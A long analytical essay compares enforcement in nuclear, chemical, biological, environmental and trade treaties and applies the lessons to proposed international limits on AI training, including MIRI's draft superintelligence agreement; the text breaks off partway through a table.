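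The snapback clause had removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions, but not from their implementation. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes Russia's delegate as saying, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that Russia and China deny the committee exists and block the appointment of its chair and experts. In September 2026, Russia's ambassador told the Council that Moscow would not allow sanctions on Tehran under any circumstances, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

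Restoring UN sanctions on Iran was likely to have little economic effect, because American sanctions had already driven away most of the country's trading partners. But the restored measures give other governments a legal basis to refuse Iran arms, missile parts and nuclear equipment.

Iran responded to the return of UN sanctions by suspending its 9 September arrangement with the IAEA for new inspections (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). As a result, the agency lost some of the access that the sanctions were meant to restore, although inspectors did visit many undamaged sites that autumn.

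### What the strikes did to inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because it had never explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, including its nuclear sites, and the United States joined in bombing those sites on 22 June. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and included more strikes on nuclear facilities. A ceasefire followed in April. The Security Council authorised neither campaign, and neither the NPT nor the 2015 deal provided for military action.

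The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). In October 2026, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to rebuild them.

The IAEA no longer knows where Iran's enriched uranium is. Before the first attack, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (The Straits Times) reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, and in the quarter before November 2026 they could visit only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. The agency has also never learned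 the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attack prevented the visit, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

Iran's conditions for readmitting inspectors have shifted. An interim agreement with the United States in June 2026 seemed to promise their return. Grossi, the head of the UN nuclear agency, said the visits would go ahead, but Iran said they had to wait for a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

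Whether the strikes moved Iran further from a bomb depends mostly on what has happened to that uranium, which nobody outside Iran can check. The strikes are not the only reason for this, since Iran had removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022, but they gave Iran a new excuse to keep inspectors out. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the bombing, and a state that believes inspectors' findings will be used to choose targets has a good reason to refuse inspections. A state that hosts AI inspectors could similarly fear that revealing the locations of its data centres would expose them to attack.

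The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The agency's statute says the board "shall" report non-compliance, but the board took fifteen months to do so. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China both voted against the report. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the move "an exercise in futility", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

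### Syria and the chemical inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention settled much more of its enforcement in advance. Its text created the OPCW, with a conference of all parties, an elected council and a staff of inspectors, and Article XII listed the penalties available to them. A preparatory commission recruited and trained the first inspectors before the convention entered into force in 1997. Any party may demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No party has used that right, probably because governments fear making a wrong accusation and facing retaliatory demands.

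Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces were accused of killing hundreds of people with sarin, a nerve agent, near Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened to strike. Within weeks, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, during the civil war. No arms control body had ever disarmed a country so quickly. A standing inspectorate made that speed possible, but Syria agreed to disarm because of the American threat and the influence of Russia, its ally.

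In Resolution 2118 of September 2013, the Security Council decided in advance to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again. The wording was the strongest the Council has, but the measures needed a further vote to take effect. After investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, Russia used its veto, blocking five draft resolutions about Syria's chemical weapons in 2017 alone. Three of them would have kept the joint investigation going. A clause modelled on snapback would have imposed sanctions unless the Council voted to stop them.

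Russia could not block action at the OPCW, where it has no veto. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization's staff identify attackers. The team formed to do this published findings in April 2020 that led to Syria losing its voting rights a year later. The United States had fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, but this evidently failed to prevent a second large attack, after which it bombed other sites with Britain and France in April 2018.

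Since Assad's government fell, the OPCW has estimated that Syria may have had more than 100 chemical weapons sites that it never declared, about four times as many as it admitted to. OPCW inspectors had reported gaps in the declaration since 2014 but could not force the government to fill them.

Russia, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, has faced a milder reaction. Britain accused it of using a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, and OPCW laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity. The parties never used Article XII against Russia, although it lost its seat on the Executive Council in November 2023 because too few of them voted for it.

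### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but provides no inspectors. A party that suspects a breach may consult the other parties, or complain to the Security Council and ask it to investigate. Only Russia has ever made such a complaint. In 2022 it asked for an inquiry into American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments chosen to keep the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing, it began to expand its biological weapons program under civilian cover, and the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States challenged that explanation in 1980, but no international body could visit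 the city, and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to visits by American and British experts, but they never saw the main military laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years. The Soviet Union had breached the Biological Weapons Convention for most of two decades, and neither it nor Russia ever faced a penalty under the convention.

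Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add an inspectorate. They began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had drafted a text that would have created an organisation, required states to declare certain facilities and allowed visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and that inspections would expose commercial secrets and defensive research. In December they proposed ending the negotiations, which never resumed. The technical objection was reasonable, since a small laboratory is much harder to recognise than an enrichment plant. Parties set up another working group on compliance in 2022.

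### How much a ready-made body achieved

The existing inspectorates were best at establishing facts. IAEA inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration within months, and knew the size of Iran's uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram until the bombing of its nuclear sites. The OPCW could keep investigating Syria after Russia ended its joint inquiry with the UN. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate, and the dispute over the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak lasted thirteen years.

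Inspectors were much worse at finding secret sites than at checking declared ones. The IAEA missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's Natanz site. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors more access to undeclared places, but each state can choose whether to accept it. Negotiators of an AI treaty would do better to include such access in the original text.

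Bodies settled in advance made little difference to the speed or size of the punishment. Syria was subject to a detailed written procedure and lost its votes after four years, while Iraq was subject to a vaguer one and lost its weapons. The outcomes follow the attitudes of the permanent members more closely:

- Iraq had no protector in 1991 and faced the harshest measures.
- Russia and China voted for sanctions on Iran from 2006 to 2010, and Iran eventually accepted limits. Since 2025 they have refused to recognise the sanctions.
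- China shielded North Korea until its first test and then agreed to sanctions. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.
- Russia protected Syria in the Security Council throughout.

Counting vetoes understates their effect because governments often drop proposals they expect to fail. For example, no one vetoed sanctions on North Korea in 1993.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* discusses one remedy, in which the Security Council would pass generic resolutions that apply to any state the IAEA reports for non-compliance. It notes that these resolutions would not affect states in good standing, so they must be clear about what counts as non-compliance. Permanent members might agree more easily before they know whose ally will be accused. But the Council has never adopted such a resolution, perhaps because each permanent member can already guess which of its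 allies would be affected.

These cases are too few to support a firm rule, and they are not a fair sample because they leave out states that inspections deterred. The IAEA inspected more than 1,400 facilities in 2025 and drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Some of those governments might have built weapons if there had been no inspections, though most probably never wanted them. Iran and Syria also appear more than once, and several outcomes depended on wars that had little to do with the treaties.

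The largest gap is in enforcement against powerful states. The Soviet Union was the only major power among the violators in the table, and it was not punished. The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept full inspection. A limit on AI training would have to apply first to the United States and China, which both hold Security Council vetoes. Snapback, which would let either country restore sanctions on the other without a vote, would not solve this by itself. Each would need to trust the other not to use it on a pretext, and each would still have to carry out the sanctions at home.

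### How inspecting AI differs from inspecting uranium

Inspectors looking for a nuclear weapons programme track uranium, a rare material. Enriching it requires specialised plants and leaves traces that a cloth swab can pick up years later, as the International Atomic Energy Agency found at undeclared sites in Iran. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has few civilian uses, so its presence alone raises questions about whether it is meant for weapons.

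*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the chips that train AI are physical too, and that large data centres and their power supplies are easy to see. But the same chips can train a forbidden model one month and serve customers the next, and a training run leaves no residue apart from records that the operator could delete. The finished model is a file. A state can copy it, which it cannot do with 440 kilograms of uranium, and hide the copies, so bombing the data centre would not remove it.

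Daley's main worry is that better inspections can expose more of the inspected state's secrets. A log detailed enough to prove that a run stayed within the limit may also reveal how a company trains its models, and better AI tools allow inspectors to infer more from the same log. Nuclear inspections carry a similar risk, but an enrichment plant's secrets matter less to a rival that already has better centrifuges. Two countries competing for the lead in AI have more to gain from each other's secrets.

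In 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake using seismographs, and Moscow suspected that inspectors would spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required on-site inspections. An AI agreement could similarly end up covering only large declared data centres and leaving out the smaller or secret ones where a breach is most likely.

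## Can enforcement be left until after signature?

Negotiators who cannot agree on penalties can sign a treaty without them and promise to settle them later. The states that negotiated the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, postponed the procedure for handling breaches, and the treaty succeeded. But they did not postpone everything, and other treaties that deferred enforcement have a worse record.

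### What Montreal's negotiators postponed

The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics, destroy it. The protocol originally required rich members to limit their production and consumption of these chemicals, halving five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and freezing three related chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol's clause on breaches, *Article 8* (UN Environment Programme), is a single sentence requiring the members to approve a procedure for handling them at their first meeting. Victor (1996) explains in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that the United States had proposed an elaborate procedure late in the talks. Some Europeans thought this was a tactic to clutter the agenda, and the negotiators lacked both the time and the agreement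 to finish it.

The members missed their own deadline. According to UNEP's *Decision I/8*, their first meeting, in 1989, only set up a group of legal experts and asked for donations to fund it. The members adopted an interim procedure in 1990, and Norway and others pressed for a tougher one. By the time the final version was adopted in 1992, some governments had reasons to want it weak. The United States lost enthusiasm after the members created a fund for poorer countries, because under a strong procedure it might have been found in breach over its contributions. Some developing countries, mainly in Latin America, were also wary of strict rules.

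The resulting procedure, set out in UNEP's *Annex IV*, relies mostly on persuasion. A member can report another member, or itself, to a committee of ten governments. The committee seeks an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations to the full membership. The members also agreed on a list of possible responses, from technical help to suspending a country's rights under the treaty, but did not commit to using any of them.

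This was enough for easy cases. In 1993 the committee invited nine governments to explain why they had not reported their data. Six came, and five brought the figures or sent them shortly beforehand. Mauritania held out until the committee recommended ending its eligibility for financial help, then reported within days. Russia and four other former communist countries reported themselves in 1995, before they missed their targets. An international environmental fund offered to pay for the changes they needed if the committee approved their plans, and Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000. Victor concludes that the committee's soft methods worked better because the committee could also make threats. He warns that a procedure negotiated after the main obligations tends to be weak, especially if the obligations are strict.

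The original text contained the harshest penalty, a set of trade bans. UNEP's *Article 4*, in its 1987 wording, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Members then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban those too. They also had to consider banning goods made using the chemicals, which could have covered many electronics. A non-member could escape the bans by proving that it met the protocol's limits. The trade penalties applied to non-members that kept using CFCs, and the committee dealt with members that fell behind.

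In 1990, three years after signature, the members agreed to pay the extra costs that developing countries would face. They started with $160 million for 1991–93 and another $80 million once India and China joined, then added $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. Developing countries also had ten more years to meet their targets.

### Which part of Montreal mattered most

The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives early results. The table shows consumption of the main CFCs and halons in tonnes, weighted by the damage each does to the ozone layer.

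| Country or region | 1986 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 364,000 | About zero | −100% |
| European Community/Union | 343,000 | 39,700 | −88% |
| Japan | 135,000 | 19,700 | −85% |
| Russia | 129,000 | 32,600 (1993) | −75% |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 | +95% |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 | +15% |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 | +193% |

Rich countries made these cuts without any penalty. Most had passed domestic laws that went faster than the protocol required, and substitutes proved cheaper than industry had predicted. DuPont, the main American producer, had said a year before signature that alternatives could be on the market within five years. Complying was therefore easier for rich countries than the treaty's negotiators believed, which makes the treaty a weaker precedent for a limit that would stop companies from building something they badly want.

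Developing countries needed more persuasion. South Korea was becoming self-sufficient in CFCs, and it expected switching away from them to cost more than the fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the trade clause threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. A year later, the members dropped the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs because experts found that detecting traces of the chemicals would cost far more than it was worth. The threat may have influenced South Korea even though the members never carried it out.

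India and China, with nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, made clear they would join only if they received enough money. Once they had joined, few significant markets remained outside the treaty, so the trade restrictions hurt the remaining countries more. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the trade clause and the fund. The treaty seems to have needed both, since the threat of trade restrictions alone had attracted few developing countries before 1990. This fits Barrett's argument that a treaty must make staying out worse than joining.

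Even the purpose of the trade clause is unclear. In a study of the protocol's trade rules, Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether they had mainly wanted to attract members or to stop factories moving to non-member countries.

Every country has since ratified the protocol. Geographical reports that countries have phased out more than 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery is uneven from year to year. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the largest in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, but it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger at the pollution levels of 2000.

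Universal membership also made the trade penalty obsolete, because there were no non-members left to punish. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman note a recent rise in emissions of one banned CFC from China. Researchers had detected the rise through air measurements, and emissions fell after the findings became public and China tightened its controls. Monitoring and publicity worked in this case, but the government had little reason to defend the polluters. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, point to a gap in the rules. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent escapes.

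An AI treaty could copy the trade clause by barring members from selling advanced chips to states that don't join. The ban would have to take effect at the start, because a state with time to stockpile chips would lose much less from it.

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

Under the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, developed countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012. Article 18 left the compliance procedure for the members' first meeting to decide and required an amendment for any procedure with binding consequences. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so a country could accept its limit without accepting a penalty for exceeding it.

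Governments settled Kyoto's compliance procedure in Marrakesh in November 2001, after President George W. Bush had rejected the protocol. Kyoto could enter into force only if countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of developed countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. Without the United States, Russia alone could prevent this, as could Japan and Canada together. These countries used this power to win generous credits for their forests and to leave open whether the penalties would be legally binding. The members adopted the procedure in December 2005 without an amendment.

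On paper, the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement system was stricter than the Montreal Protocol's. The enforcement branch of Kyoto's expert committee could rule against a country by a three-quarters vote, so the accused country could not block a decision. A country that exceeded its emissions limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next period's allowance for every excess tonne. It would also have to submit a plan for catching up and could not sell emission permits.

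The branch did use the last of these penalties. Between 2008 and 2011 it suspended six countries, including Greece and Ukraine, from emissions trading because of faulty records. Most corrected them and regained their trading rights within a year. The penalty was quick, and each country could end it by fixing its own records.

The deduction of 1.3 tonnes was much weaker, because it applied to limits that did not yet exist. A country could negotiate a looser limit to make room for the deduction, or accept no limit at all.

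Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but they were more than 15 per cent above it. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that it would withdraw, saying that compliance would cost about C$14 billion, largely for foreign permits. The protocol required a year's notice, so Canada left on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the period ended. Canada had already refused a limit for the next period, so the committee would have had nothing to deduct from even if Canada had stayed.

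Canada never faced a ruling, and the countries that stayed all met their targets, though nine did so only by buying permits. That record excludes Canada, the country for which the penalty mattered most. An AI treaty whose penalties applied only to current members would likewise encourage states to leave to avoid them. Negotiators could require a departing state to give up chips it had received under the treaty, or keep its duties in force until inspectors had settled any open case.

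### Why Paris has no penalties

The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change drew the opposite lesson from Kyoto. They wanted every large emitter to take part, including the United States, China and India. President Barack Obama's administration could not expect the Senate to approve binding targets, and developing countries resisted limits imposed from outside. Each country therefore sets its own target and must replace it every five years. The agreement requires countries to submit targets and report on progress, but not to meet their targets.

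Article 15 of the Paris Agreement created a committee of twelve experts that must act in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. Governments agreed on its detailed rules in December 2018. The committee can open a case on its own initiative if a country fails to submit a target or a required report. It cannot judge whether a target is ambitious enough, and it can only offer advice, recommend a plan or publish a finding.

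This design attracted participants quickly. On 22 April 2016, the first day for signing, 174 countries and the European Union signed the agreement, and it entered into force that November. The Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years to enter into force. By 2025, only Iran, Libya and Yemen had not joined the newer agreement, though the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

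Ambition has grown more slowly. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, or 2.3–2.5°C if countries carried out all their pledges. The agreement aims for well below 2°C. The forecast in 2015 was 3–3.5°C. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain part of the improvement since then, and it is hard to say how much the agreement contributed. Fewer than fifteen members submitted new targets by the February 2025 deadline.

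The Paris Agreement shows how much easier it is to attract members without penalties. In *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, a review of 147 articles, Kalfagianni and Young (2022) note a related choice between binding treaties with weak terms and stronger informal deals that avoid ratification. Slow progress still has some value for the climate, because every tonne of avoided emissions helps. But a limit on superintelligence could fail if a single state ignored it, even if all the others complied.

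### How trade rulings gained force and then lost it

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries signed in 1947, is the best example of adding strong enforcement later. Its members could authorise a country to retaliate against a rule-breaker, but they did so only once in 47 years, in 1952, when they let the Netherlands restrict imports of American wheat flour in response to American limits on dairy products. The Dutch never used the permission. Rulings came to need the consent of every member, including the country that had lost the case.

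Several things made change possible in the talks of 1986–94. The United States had begun to punish other countries for their trade practices under its own law, and its partners were willing to accept stricter common rules if these would restrain it. The United States also wanted rulings that the losing side could not block. Governments negotiated the new procedure alongside agreements on services, farming and patents, and had to accept nearly all of it as one package.

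Since 1995, the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have had to accept a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, vote to reject it. The losing country normally has no more than 15 months to change its policy. If it doesn't, the winner may raise tariffs by an amount equal to the harm the winner suffers. In 2002 arbitrators allowed the EU to retaliate against up to $4 billion of American trade a year over a tax break for exporters, and Congress repealed it in 2004.

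Equal retaliation suits large economies. In 2007 Antigua and Barbuda won the right to impose $21 million a year in retaliation on the United States over online gambling. It never used that right, and American policy did not change. Under equal retaliation, a violator that is caught also loses only about what it gained, a weakness Iklé identified in arms control.

The strongest part of the system depended on an older rule, because appeals went to a seven-member Appellate Body whose seats could be filled only by consensus. The United States, which complained that the body exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines, blocked every appointment from 2017. On 11 December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needed to hear a case. Since then, a losing country has been able to stop a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear. Indonesia did this in 2022 after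 losing a case about nickel ore, and the United States did so in January 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The EU, China and others have set up a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, but it does not bind the United States.

The drafters had removed the losing party's veto over rulings but still let any member veto judges. Negotiators of an AI treaty would need to check for similar vetoes at each step enforcement depends on, such as choosing inspectors, approving budgets and renewing mandates.

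### A framework convention for AI

Some scholars propose designing treaties from the start to allow later additions. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine a framework convention on AI, a general treaty whose members add specific duties through later treaties called protocols. Such a convention usually states its goals, imposes broad duties and creates a regular conference of members with a secretariat. The broad duties bind members from the start, but members need protocols to make them precise. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is also called a framework convention, but Villalobos and Maas have in mind a separate treaty open to the whole world.

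Supporters of leaving enforcement until after signature argue that vague common duties could keep the United States and its allies in the same system as China and the countries of the Global South, when they might otherwise form rival treaties. A wide scope would let countries accept safety rules in exchange for shared benefits. Later protocols could also reflect better knowledge of the technology. This responds to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people can shape a technology most easily before they understand its effects. A detailed treaty might lock in mistakes for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

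There are also serious objections to agreeing on a framework convention first and adding enforcement protocols later. Some governments may treat the minimum duties as all they need to do. Others may ratify the convention but refuse the protocols that give it force. A framework may also give the impression that states have dealt with AI, and reduce the pressure for anything better. If governments choose a vague treaty because they cannot agree on details, they will probably struggle to agree on them later too.

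The climate convention took effect in 1994, and its two main successors, Kyoto and Paris, followed 11 and 22 years later. The biodiversity convention took effect in 1993, and its protocols on modified organisms and genetic resources followed 10 and 21 years later. The Montreal Protocol took effect only a few months after the ozone framework convention, but the convention had taken years to negotiate, and the discovery of the ozone hole soon after its signing created unusual urgency.

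Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The first text would contain firm rules on matters where states already agree, and an institution would verify compliance immediately. If states would not accept that, the conference could develop a basic monitoring system without a protocol. The text would also list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and could make access to markets or AI benefits depend on compliance.

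The weak point is the claim that agreement already exists. The evidence cited is UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and a growing view that states should prohibit some systems. The possible bans cover highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, may not share human goals, or are very easy to misuse. Governments can endorse trustworthy AI and still reject all of these bans. The firm rules might then cover only minor matters, leaving the hard ones to protocols as before.

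*Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, recommends the same sequence for China's proposed world AI organisation, so that duties can grow as consensus permits. The post would confine the organisation to civilian AI and leave military uses to separate treaties. This limit would probably make the organisation easier to found, but a government could then move a forbidden training run into a military programme.

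### Starting talks before the content is settled

Sceptics of an AI treaty often object that nobody knows what it should contain. Supporters answer that governments seldom know this when they start negotiating. Trade negotiators begin with a shared wish for more trade and learn each other's limits as they bargain. Nuclear arms control also advanced one treaty at a time. The technical rules don't have to be final either. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member after six months, with no need for ratification. A threshold for AI training could be adjusted in the same way.

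This is a good argument for starting negotiations, provided states share a goal. Governments began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021 with very different aims, such as fairer access to vaccines and stronger health systems, and produced a text with few firm commitments. Preventing unsafe superintelligence is a clearer goal, as supporters of an AI treaty say, but the American government has not accepted it as a subject for international regulation.

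The argument does not show that states should sign before they settle the penalties. The pandemic negotiators separated adoption from signature. In May 2025, governments adopted the main text but left the sharing of virus samples and the resulting vaccines to an annex. They decided not to open the agreement for signature until they had agreed on that annex, which let the countries that cared most about it keep their bargaining power.

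Delay after signature is a particular problem for AI agreements. For three treaties, the table lists how long it took to complete the compliance rules and how much larger a forbidden training run could become in that time if developers outside the limit made their runs four times larger each year.

| Treaty | Text agreed | Compliance rules complete | Gap | Growth in training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
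| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | December 2018 | 3 years | 64 times |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | November 1992 | 5 years | About 1,000 times |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | December 2005 | 8 years | About 65,000 times |

Limited chips and electricity would probably slow growth before it reached the larger figures. But even three years is too long a wait for an AI agreement, because in Gan's model a country that secretly resumes development catches up faster the longer the agreement has lasted.

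Leaving enforcement until after signature also gives some states more power to block it. The United States turned against a strong Montreal procedure once it might apply to American payments, and Russia and Japan softened Kyoto's rules when the treaty could not enter into force without their ratification. In an AI treaty, the state with the most advanced models could gain most from weak penalties. Once its rivals have limited their own training, they have less to bargain with, and the leading state can let the talks drag on.

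Settling every enforcement detail before signature also has a drawback, because AI development would continue without limits while governments negotiated. Fearon's model suggests that they may negotiate longer over terms they expect to be enforceable. Whether it is worse to delay the treaty or its penalties depends on whether a treaty without penalties would restrain the most advanced developers at all. If only honest developers complied, signing early could give cheaters an advantage.

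Negotiators could reduce both risks by deciding in advance what happens if the later talks fail. The text could list provisional penalties that apply from the first day and remain until two thirds of the members agree on replacements. A state that disliked the penalties would have a reason to negotiate quickly, because stalling would keep them in force. The snapback clause in the Iran deal relied on the same kind of default.

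## What enforcement do draft treaties on advanced AI specify?

The prominent AI agreements that governments have endorsed contain no penalties, so the most detailed enforcement clauses come from researchers. The most complete draft is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe. Under this draft, an international council could rule on a breach within days. As a last resort, any party could sabotage or bomb a violator's data centres, though no party would have to supply forces.

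MIRI has published the draft in three forms. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) revised it that November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI published a *Summary* of the revised text in May 2026.

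### What the MIRI draft prohibits

Every party promises not to develop superintelligence, which the web draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, so the working rules limit computing power instead:

- Below 10²² FLOP, companies may train models without telling anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government must report the run before it starts, hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The agency running the treaty can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.
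- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. So is using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the one in the imagined twelve-state treaty. It is also below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI gives for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, so parties would be banning training at a scale their companies have already reached. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

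Better algorithms would also erode any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and would escape reporting. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and more powerful chips. Each party must set up a domestic agency to penalise researchers who break these rules, but chooses the penalties itself. Inspectors may interview former AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, since a small group could do some of the research on ordinary computers, and a government that wanted the results could tell its agency not to enforce the rules.

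Chips are easier to control. Within 120 days, parties must move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. According to the web draft, 16 of these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor the declared sites. If the agency cannot establish what some chips are doing, their owner must switch them off. This is close to an automatic penalty, because nobody has to prove a breach first.

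Another clause removes the need to prove intent by treating any unauthorised AI development beyond the draft's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that slightly exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore fall into the same category as a secret state programme. The company's main protection against an extreme response would be the requirement that any response be necessary and proportionate.

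### Who would govern the agreement

The web draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency modelled on the OPCW. A conference of all the parties sets its budget and policy, and a technical secretariat does the daily work. An Executive Council approves surprise inspections and rules on breaches. Its 15 members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that the conference elects. Each member has one vote and a majority decides, so no country has a veto, and eight members could in principle approve a surprise inspection of an American or Chinese data centre.

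In MIRI's summary, by contrast, the council initially consists of only the United States and China and acts by unanimous consensus. A Coalition Technical Body replaces the secretariat, and any training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues justify the two-member council by the countries' lead in AI, and argue that an agreement is easier to adjust if fewer parties have to consent. Other powerful states could join later.

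Washington and Beijing would surely find this version easier to accept, but it would be harder to enforce against either of them. If the unanimity rule applies even when one of the two is accused, the accused government could block both the inspection and the ruling, much as a permanent member can in the Security Council. The accuser would then have to rely on its own intelligence, which the agreement commits both countries to use, and on responses that need no council vote. A deadlock could push the two countries to act alone sooner than majority voting would.

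Under both versions, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This is a sensible way to keep rules from going out of date while diplomats discuss them, though with a two-member council, either country could end a stricter limit after 30 days by withholding approval.

The web draft would fund the agency through compulsory dues, set on a scale derived from the UN's. The dues would pay for staff and inspections, but the draft creates no fund for sanctions or military action.

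### One breach, followed through the articles

Suppose State X has joined the agreement under the web draft's terms. It hides 1,000 H100 chips in a warehouse and starts a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, the run will take about four months. Two weeks after it starts, an engineer at the site contacts the agency.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | What other parties must do |
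|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The agency compares the engineer's report with intelligence from governments | Each government chooses what intelligence to share | Offer the engineer asylum or similar protection |
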